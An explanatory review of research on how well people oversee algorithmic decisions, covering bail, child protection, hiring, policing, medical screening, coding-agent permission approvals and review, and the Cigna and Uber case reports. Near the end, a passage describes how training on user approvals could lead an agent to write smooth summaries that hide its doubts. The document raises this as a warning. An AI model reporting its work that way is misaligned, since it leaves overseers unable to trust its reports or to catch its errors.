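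A rule change in Kentucky made it possible to measure the effect of a recommendation separately from the effect of the risk score behind it. Judges setting bail (the conditions for release before trial) saw risk scores but no recommendations until June 2011, according to *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a newsletter summary by Plausibly Exogenous. After that, they also saw recommendations, but only for defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. The predictions themselves had not changed, as McKay notes in *Who decides?* (2025), an article about the research.

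Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability for mistakes. If a defendant commits a crime after she releases him, she can point out that she followed the official advice. This evidence measures how much a recommendation influences judges, not whether the additional lenient decisions were right.

Judges also ignored advice to be lenient more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to risk scores. The tool increased racial disparities in release and did not increase releases overall. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that judges in counties with more white residents followed the tool more closely, which also widened the gap. Researchers can find this pattern by comparing how judges treated defendants for whom the tool gave the same advice, without knowing which defendants would have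 got into trouble.

### Bail judges who did better than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues addressed the missing outcomes in a study of 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention for the riskiest 16 per cent of defendants and release for the rest. Judges overrode about 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain. The law allowed judges to consider only whether a defendant would commit "pretrial misconduct" (missing a court date or getting arrested again), so the researchers had a clearer standard for assessing decisions than they would have had in sentencing.

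To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of her defendants, they estimated how many would have committed misconduct if the court had instead released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. Her own records did not show how all of those low-scoring defendants would have behaved, because she had detained some of them. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use the records of colleagues who had released nearly everyone with similar scores.

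Suppose that judges who released 80 per cent of low-scoring defendants saw 14 per cent of those they released commit misconduct, and that judges who released 90 per cent saw 15 per cent do so. Extending that line to a judge who releases all of them gives 16 per cent. This estimates the algorithm's misconduct rate, including the people whom a particular judge detained. If 18 per cent of the defendants that judge released committed misconduct, her overrides added two percentage points.

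On average, the judges' discretion increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10 per cent, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random choices. The results were similar for missed court dates alone and for new arrests alone, so the less accurate judges were not simply worrying about a different kind of misconduct.

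The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so a court could not have told them apart by counting overrides. The two groups also had similar demographics, politics and years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The more accurate and less accurate judges seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an address in another state, which did little to predict misconduct. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent offence while on release. In a survey, they gave far more weight than the more accurate judges to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and money. The more accurate judges were also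 more likely to require treatment or counselling, and less likely to demand a cash deposit.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls the evidence about relevant information suggestive because the study had only 62 judges. The estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise to identify reliably who was better than the algorithm. Even if a court accepted the finding that about six of its judges should keep the power to override, it would not know which judges those were.

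Putting judges under pressure doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before re-election, judges were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct barely changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior. The election seems to have lowered their threshold for detaining people without making them better at predicting misconduct.

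### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

When someone calls the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a staff member decides whether to send an investigator to the family. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown staff a score from 1 to 20 that predicts events such as a child's removal from home. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool marks the investigation as "mandatory", though staff can still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

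For a time, the tool displayed some wrong scores because a fault made the database return zeros for facts it should have counted, such as a family's past contact with the agency. After the county discovered the fault, the researchers could compare the displayed score with a recalculated one. They used records from the tool's first 17 months, leaving out cases in which the law required an investigation or the family already had one open.

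Among cases with the same displayed score, staff investigated more often when the recalculated score was higher, so they were not simply following the screen. When the displayed score was from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases whose score should have been higher, and only about 30 per cent of the others. They also investigated cases that should have been mandatory to investigate at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even if the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

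Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake. At lower displayed scores, investigation rates did not differ as clearly between correct scores and overestimates. Some of the wrongly marked cases may have deserved an investigation anyway, since staff investigated about 45 per cent of all cases. Staff also needed a supervisor's permission to close a marked case, so disagreeing took extra effort.

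The recalculated score is also a prediction, so matching it doesn't prove that staff were right. De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at what happened after the investigators' visits. Among families with displayed scores from 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This supports the decisions to investigate, but there is no similar check on families that staff did not investigate.

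Staff had three advantages that many reviewers lack. They knew what the caller had said, which the tool did not use. They could look up the family's history in the county's own records, where the facts were still correct. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would do as well.

This is the strongest field evidence that reviewers can catch a system's errors, because the errors were accidental and experienced staff were making real decisions. But the staff may not have known they were catching errors. Someone who hears a caller describe a frightening situation and then finds three earlier reports in the records will probably send an investigator whether the screen shows 12 or 18, so the child benefits but nobody reports the fault. The doctors in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound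 experiment also rejected many wrong recommendations, but few noticed that the system had broken down.

The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the fault, because staff would have seen the zeros. But staff might also have relied on the list instead of opening the original records, and they would then have missed more.

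Judges in Maryland did not show the same ability when human error produced wrong sentencing recommendations. An earlier study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that the judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied the Allegheny tool's effect on racial disparities. In their simulation, the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The gap in staff's actual decisions was 9 points. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes this as workers reducing the tool's bias by overriding erroneous decisions. The smaller gap doesn't quite establish that, because staff could have narrowed it by sparing Black families needless investigations or by missing children in danger. We would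 need to know what later happened to the children to tell which.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used hospital records to find out. A Colorado county gave its child protection teams a similar score, also from 1 to 20, for about half of the families reported to them, chosen at random. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Because hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone has investigated the family, the researchers could compare all the children in both groups.

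Children in the group with scores had about 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions involving an injury, roughly 132 per 1,000 children instead of 166. This difference was just short of conventional statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six components in advance but not the way of combining them, which makes this result somewhat less secure, though several other ways of combining them gave similar results.

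The teams achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores. They did not do more investigations or send more investigators to children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 6 per cent of the children they visited when teams had no score, and on about 11 per cent when teams had one. A high score mostly reflected a long history with the agency, and 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children had already had an investigation in the past year. Another visit may have added little for them.

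When teams had a score, they wrote more often in their meeting notes about siblings, custody, and what had changed since earlier reports. The improvement was mostly in difficult cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score made it easier for teams to piece together the family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation, which the algorithm didn't have.

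The trial compares teams that had the score with teams that didn't, so it is evidence that the tool helped the teams. It is less certain that the teams did better than the algorithm would have alone, because the law didn't allow a comparison group in which the algorithm made the decisions. Grimon and Mills estimated the results for such a group and concluded that the teams with the score probably did better. They also found that teams with the score investigated low-scoring Black children much less often than teams without it, at rates close to those for other children. But only 170 of the children were Black, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

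### Hiring managers and police officers

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire a yellow applicant even when a green one was available. The researchers judged these choices by how long workers stayed, which matters in jobs with high turnover. People hired after the test's introduction stayed about 15 per cent longer on average, but the more often managers overrode the test, the worse their hires were, as Angelova and colleagues also note.

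A firm never sees how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Hoffman and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing managers who faced similar applicants, and by examining green applicants whom a manager passed over but hired later. These applicants tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants the manager preferred. Length of stay is a narrow measure, and a manager might reasonably prefer someone who works harder but leaves sooner. But the researchers found no sign that managers who overrode the test got more productive workers.

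Police officers who check facial-recognition matches can find out much sooner whether a match is right. London's Metropolitan Police tested cameras that compared passers-by with a list of wanted people, and Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, of the University of Essex, watched six of these trials for a 2019 report. The system produced 42 matches that the researchers could assess. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and accepted 26. Four of the 26 people disappeared into the crowd, and officers stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that the system had matched 14 of them incorrectly.

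Officers accepted far more matches than turned out to be correct, although they rejected more than a third. Nobody checked the identity of the 16 people they let pass, so it is not known whether any of them was wanted. Facial recognition has become much more accurate since then, so the error rate is out of date. A false match in the street usually delays someone by a few minutes, whereas people wrongly arrested by detectives after a computer search have spent days in jail.

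### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

The Swedish MASAI trial tested software that decided how many radiologists would read each mammogram. One radiologist read the scans with lower risk scores and two read those with the highest. The radiologists also saw the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on high-risk scans. They made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests, although the plan was to recall women with the riskiest 1 per cent of scans unless the software's alarm was obviously false. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without the software.

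Sánchez reports the results of three analyses of the trial. With the software, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. The most recent analysis counted "interval" cancers, which appear after a normal result and before the next screening. They include many of the cancers that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result shows that screening with the software was not meaningfully worse.

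With the software, screening caught 6.4 of about 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women, or 80.5 per cent, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women, and finding those would raise the percentage without improving anyone's health. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. It also compared two complete screening arrangements, so the main results don't show whether the radiologist or the software was right when they disagreed, or whether the software alone would have done better.

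In PRAIM, a German study of about 463,000 women that Eisemann and colleagues published in 2025, two radiologists still read every scan. The software tagged more than half of the scans as normal. It also checked the radiologists' readings through a "safety net". If a radiologist called a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted her to look again.

Radiologists received about 4,000 of these alerts and accepted about 1,100, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or roughly one for every five alerts accepted. They also sent about 8,000 scans that the software had tagged as normal to a meeting of colleagues, and 20 of those women, about one in 400, had cancer. Whether finding those 20 cancers justifies the extra work depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless recall. The women whose alerts the radiologists rejected had no further tests, so any cancers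 among them would be found only later.

Overall, screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. But radiologists in PRAIM chose whether to use the software for each scan, rather than having it assigned at random. The researchers adjusted for known differences between the two groups of women, but other differences might still have affected the result. MASAI was randomised, so its similar finding on detection is reassuring.

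### Colonoscopies after the AI is switched off

Bainbridge predicted that people who rely on automation would lose the skills they need when it fails. The best-known measurement of this in medicine comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked only at colonoscopies that doctors did without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

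A fall of six points is unlikely to be pure chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 10.5 points, but it may not reflect a loss of skill. The researchers did not randomly assign clinics or doctors to use the AI, so the patients in the later period could have been healthier, or the clinics busier. Sánchez treats such before-and-after comparisons as a source of hypotheses. The study covered only 19 doctors, all very experienced, and three months seems a short time to lose a skill learned over thousands of procedures.

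Loss of attention would fit that timescale better. A doctor used to the AI drawing a box around each growth may search the screen less actively when the AI is off. If so, a reminder or a few days without the AI might restore her performance, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

Even if the whole fall is real, using AI could still find more adenomas overall. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, detection rose from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent and from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent when doctors had the AI. If a clinic gains about nine points with the AI on, as in the second trial, and loses six with it off, its overall detection rate rises as long as it uses the AI in more than 40 per cent of procedures. These numbers come from different countries and doctors, so the threshold is only a rough guide. Patients lose out when their clinic has the AI switched off or their doctor moves to a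 hospital without it.

### A stethoscope that doctors stopped using

A system can also fail to help because few people use it. The TRICORDER trial gave 96 of 205 general practices in north-west London an AI stethoscope that checks for heart failure, an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation, and valve disease in about 15 seconds. ICT&health, a Dutch trade magazine, reports that after a year these practices had diagnosed no more cases of any of the three conditions than the other 109. Within the year, 40 per cent of the practices with the stethoscope had stopped using it, and another 40 per cent used it little.

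This may have been due to the extra work rather than algorithm aversion. Staff had to type the results into the patient's record by hand and arrange any follow-up tests themselves, and 61 per cent of them named poor fit with their working routine as an important obstacle. A few minutes of extra work is a serious burden in a short appointment, even for a doctor who trusts the result.

Patients whom doctors examined with the stethoscope were diagnosed with heart conditions more often than patients who had the usual examination. That comparison is weaker than the one between practices, because doctors may have chosen the stethoscope for patients they already suspected of having heart disease. Because practices were randomly assigned, the trial can show the effect of the health service supplying the device, but not what would have happened if doctors had kept using it.

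### Information, time and feedback

The settings differ in what reviewers knew, how long they had, and whether they could find out later that they had been wrong.

| Reviewers | Information besides the system's output | Time | Outcomes they could learn about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges | A short report on the defendant | Hearings usually under five minutes | Misconduct by people they released |
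| Allegheny hotline staff | The call and the county's records | Enough to look up the family | Investigators' findings, if they sent one |
| Colorado teams | The allegation, the records and each other's views | Often minutes, with about a quarter of discussions lasting 15 or more | Investigators' findings, if they sent one |
| Hiring managers | Applications and interviews | Probably days | How long the people they hired stayed |
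| London police officers | The sight of the person | Seconds or minutes | The identity of people they stopped |
| Breast radiologists | Their own reading of the scan | A normal reading | Test results after a recall, and some missed cancers later |

In the most encouraging cases, people had information that the algorithm did not use. But such information was not enough for bail judges, most of whom used it badly, or for hiring managers, who had met the applicants. The difference may be how closely the information relates to the outcome. A caller's description of a child's injuries is direct evidence about that child, while a manager's impression from an interview is weaker evidence of whether someone will still be in the job next year.

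The effect of having more time is harder to judge. The Allegheny staff could open the original records, while the bail judges usually decided from the report before the hearing began. But the two jobs differ in so many other ways that we can't attribute the results to time. The police officers had very little time but got quick feedback. They still accepted many false matches, though six trials gave them few chances to learn from the feedback.

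A bail judge may hear that a defendant she released committed a crime, but, like the researchers, she never learns whether someone she detained would have returned to court. Because she sees evidence of only one kind of mistake, she could become more severe over the years without becoming more accurate.

A bank could close the same gap at a modest cost. Suppose it lent to 50 applicants chosen at random from those the model recommended but the officer refused. If 10 of them defaulted, the bank would lose up to £100,000, and the bank and the officer would learn that about four in five of those refusals had been unnecessary. A court could do something similar by releasing a random sample of the defendants whom the algorithm rates as safe but the judge would detain, though it would have to be willing to accept responsibility for any crimes they committed.

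## Surveys and usage records on how often people check

Many workers admit to using AI output they haven't checked, and logs from one widely used coding tool show that people approve nearly every action that needs their permission. Neither finding shows how many errors they missed. Survey answers depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and the logs don't show whether people read anything before they clicked.

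### What people say they do

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The New Times reported in *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* that 66 per cent said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and 56 per cent said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

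University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust in AI global insights 2025 Australia snapshot* (2025) reports that 57 per cent of the Australian respondents had "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy". This figure does not show how often they did so, because it counts a worker who checked 199 answers out of 200 the same as one who checked none. It also does not separate minor uses, such as a joke for a colleague's leaving card, from serious ones, such as a clause in a contract.

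The figure for mistakes has a different problem, since people can report only the mistakes they found out about. Someone who never checks may therefore report fewer than a careful colleague.

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. For each example, people said whether they had thought critically and how much effort it took compared with working without AI. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people more confident in their own ability reported more. Participants also described spending less effort on gathering information and more on verifying it.

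This fits the laboratory evidence on overreliance, but it is a correlation between answers that each person gave in one sitting. People may have trusted the AI most on easy tasks, where there was little to think about. They may also not realize when they have stopped checking carefully. Most participants in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment did not notice that the system had broken down, so their account of how well they had monitored it would have been unreliable.

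In the AMA's November 2024 survey of nearly 1,200 US physicians, 47 per cent ranked increased oversight as the regulatory step that would do most to raise their trust in AI tools. Doctors would not necessarily provide that oversight themselves, and the result does not measure how often they check the tools' output.

Conversation logs give a more favourable picture of users than the Melbourne survey does. In a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), a Stanford team analysed roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. People set the direction in nearly three-quarters of them, and usually adapted the output instead of using it word for word. The two findings are compatible, because most people could have skipped a check at some point while adapting most of what they received. People can also adapt a text without checking it, for example by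 softening the tone of a letter but leaving in a wrong figure. Claude sorted the conversations into categories, and the researchers could not read the originals to check its sorting.

### Permission requests from coding agents

A coding agent is a program that writes software by editing files and running commands over many steps. Until August 2026, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, by default asked the developer for permission before each action, which put her in the loop dozens or hundreds of times a day.

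Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concluded that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

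That is plausible, but an interruption need not mean that someone caught an error. By Claude's own classification, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17 per cent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more steering. The approval data covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such unusually heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

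Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. But when the agent presented a plan for the whole task, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time.

Anthropic treats the gap as a sign that people read plans but approve commands without reading them. This is probably partly right, but a plan also gives a developer more to disagree with. She may reject a sound plan because she wants the program built another way, whereas many commands only list files or run a test.

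### What an approval rate leaves out

The error formula for the loan officer also works for permission requests. If *e* is now the share of requests that a careful developer would refuse, *c* the share of those that the user does refuse, and *f* the share of sound requests that the user refuses by mistake, then

rejection rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

A log gives only the left-hand side of the equation, a refusal rate of 3 per cent, and the three terms on the right remain unknown. Suppose two developers each receive 1,000 requests, 30 of them dangerous. One refuses exactly those 30. The other refuses 30 at random, so she stops about one dangerous request and approves about 29. Both developers approve 97 per cent of requests.

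To tell them apart, an employer would need to measure *e*, *c* and *f* separately. Experts could examine a random sample of requests to estimate *e*. Planting dangerous requests would give *c*, and re-examining the requests that users refused would help to estimate *f*. Mitchell and colleagues, who call planted errors "canaries", suggest that a missed canary should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also propose signs of fading attention that are easier to collect, such as review times that fall while approvals stay constant, or a reviewer who asks for no more information when the stakes rise. These signs are indirect, since an expert may read faster. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. For example, a reviewer whose employer times her can leave the page open without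 reading it.

Anthropic did plant errors when it paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. It replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. They refused about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session, and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more other requests.

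If ordinary users were equally poor at refusing dangerous requests, and never refused safe ones, a 3 per cent rejection rate would mean that 22 per cent of requests were dangerous. That is hard to believe, so most real refusals are probably for reasons other than danger.

Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers had refused nearly 15 per cent of the commands it blocked, but only six, or about 5 per cent, of the 116 it missed. As with the bank's forged payslips, people were even more likely to miss what the software missed, so a developer who reviewed everything after the automated check would have stopped very few additional commands.

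Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was using the study to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not risking their own projects, and developers protecting their employer's database might check more carefully. Those who had clicked through 50 requests may have been hasty from the start. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. Software that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053, so a buyer would also want to know how often the testers and the software each stop safe commands. Even so, a catch rate of 5 per cent is so low that a much more careful group could still miss most dangerous commands.

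### Reviewing the finished code

Developers can also catch an agent's mistakes when a colleague reviews a proposed change before it becomes part of the shared code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' changes to open-source projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and the share that asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. The rest were mostly comments without a verdict. Reviewers also wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on particular lines of code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first.

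Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have approved more often because they had learned that the agents deserved more trust, because they had too much to review, or out of habit. They favour habit because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on and more reason to approve. The rise did follow the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the date, which is evidence against a general improvement in the agents. Without a measure of code quality, the cause remains uncertain.

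*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that merged into the shared code | 91% | 85% |
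| Changes with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a human review that included a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's total volume of changes grew even faster, to 3.1 times its earlier level, because it also had more developers. On these figures, for every 100 changes before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number that people reviewed rose from 89 to roughly 211, and the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

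Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent. He and colleagues call this "essentially flat", but it means the share of changes that failed to merge rose by two-thirds.

One possible explanation is that much of the old human review caught little, so the company lost little by dropping it. The AI reviewers may also have caught what people would have caught, and the company may have kept its people on the riskier changes. A more worrying possibility is that the damage had not appeared yet, because someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change, and code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble only years later. He and colleagues claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

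When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those labelled as AI's were about as likely as others to get a human review. After the mandate, they received about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to merging. Human review seems to have fallen because the volume of work doubled the load on each reviewer, not because reviewers approved AI's work without checking it.

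Records from other projects are also mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes merged faster than people's, but changes from four of the five agents attracted more comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers code from AI developers and other large organisations, found a typical gap in human review of 8.1 percentage points between AI-assisted and other changes. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that much of it comes from a few very productive people whose changes get little review.

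### Whether agents weaken their own overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is a design problem and that telling users to be more careful won't solve it. An agent's user has to check that its actions are safe while trying to do her own work. To judge one request properly, she must remember the plan, what the agent has already done and what could go wrong next, and the text describing all this arrives faster than she can read it. So she takes shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan. She also gets less practice at the work itself and becomes less able to recognise a bad step.

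They add that training can make this worse. Suppose an agent can end a task with either a candid summary that lists three doubts or a smooth one that lists none. A tired user approves the smooth one sooner. If the developer treats approvals as a sign of quality and trains the next version on them, that version will produce more smooth summaries, even if nobody intends it to, and its users will have even less to make them stop and think.

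The testers' results support the part of the argument about repeated requests, since their refusals fell from 17 to 5 per cent as the requests mounted. The usage records can't support the part about fading skill, because they contain no test of what users can do without the agent. The training loop is a warning about a mechanism that Mitchell and colleagues call potential.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The rise in interruptions among experienced users gives the objection some support, if those interruptions came at the right moments.

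### Approving every step or stepping in

Anthropic set out an alternative in February, before Mitchell and colleagues' paper. It argued that rules requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that it matters more whether someone is in a position to intervene. This would move the developer from in the loop to on the loop. Anthropic sells the agent and gains when it runs for longer, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic's motives.

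Suppose an agent makes 300 requests in a day, three of them dangerous, and the developer has 30 minutes to check them. If she reviews them all, she has six seconds for each. If software passes her only the 15 most suspicious, including two of the three dangerous ones, she has two minutes for each. She can then catch at most two, so she does better with the software only if her catch rate at six seconds is less than two-thirds of her catch rate at two minutes. Rates like the testers' would easily meet this condition.

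The arrangement depends on the software choosing well, because the developer will never see the third dangerous request. It is safer where mistakes are reversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its general service for businesses and programmers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A company could require a person's approval for irreversible actions and let the rest run, provided the software can tell which are which. Code is also unusually easy to test before anyone uses it, whereas a lawyer may need nearly as long to check a contract written by an agent as to write it.

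Many developers no longer check each step. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) examined 50 published designs for letting an agent work by itself. Only one relied mainly on a person to verify the result, while half relied on automatic tests with a definite answer.

Mitchell and colleagues would accept part of this, since they recommend setting limits within which an agent may act freely and grouping related actions so that a person can judge them together. The remaining disagreement is about the person who waits to step in. According to Bainbridge, people can't keep an effective watch for much more than half an hour when little happens, and by January the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Stepping in only occasionally also saves attention but doesn't preserve skill. A developer who steps in twice a day gets less practice than one who writes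 the code, and the two cases that reach her will probably be the hardest. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want overseers to keep doing some of the work without AI, which takes up part of the time the agent was supposed to save the employer.

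## Case reports of failed and successful human review

Accident investigations, court records and journalism describe individual failures of human review in far more detail than experiments or usage logs do. They often record what the reviewer saw, how long she had, whether she could have refused, and who took the blame. Some reviewers in these cases had almost no chance of catching the error, while others had weeks to check and didn't. The cases can't show how common either situation is, because an error that a reviewer corrects rarely gets into the news.

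### Batch denials at Cigna

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, used a system called PXDX (procedure-to-diagnosis) to compare claims with a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each illness. If a claim didn't match the list, the system sent it to one of the company's doctors for denial. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed that they had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

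One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken about 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for the same two months.

The doctors' job was to decide whether treatment was medically necessary, so formally they could have refused to sign. But they had little basis for disagreeing with the system, and Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared cases.

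One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, whose blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Van Terheyden, a doctor himself, kept appealing until an outside reviewer found in his favour, seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal a PXDX denial, so appeals would have exposed few of its mistakes.

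Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". It said that the system speeds up payment for routine tests and that, because the review comes after treatment, no patient goes without care. Alan Muney, who led the system's development, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. He may be right about many of those claims, because the documents show how fast the doctors worked but not how many denials were wrong.

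Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, because its doctors controlled PXDX. In March 2025 a federal judge rejected that reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). California and Arizona now have laws against this kind of sign-off.

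The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), so he was deciding whether the patients' allegations could support a case, not whether they were true. He also accepted Cigna's evidence that it had not used PXDX to deny three plaintiffs' claims. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in the case.

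### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

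The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber had not designed the software to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It still didn't brake then, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking to avoid violent reactions to false alarms and let the operator take over. The car gave no warning during that second, and an alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

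Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where the NTSB said she had put it. But her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on another phone, Newsday (2023) reported.

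The operator could have braked or steered at any moment, and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

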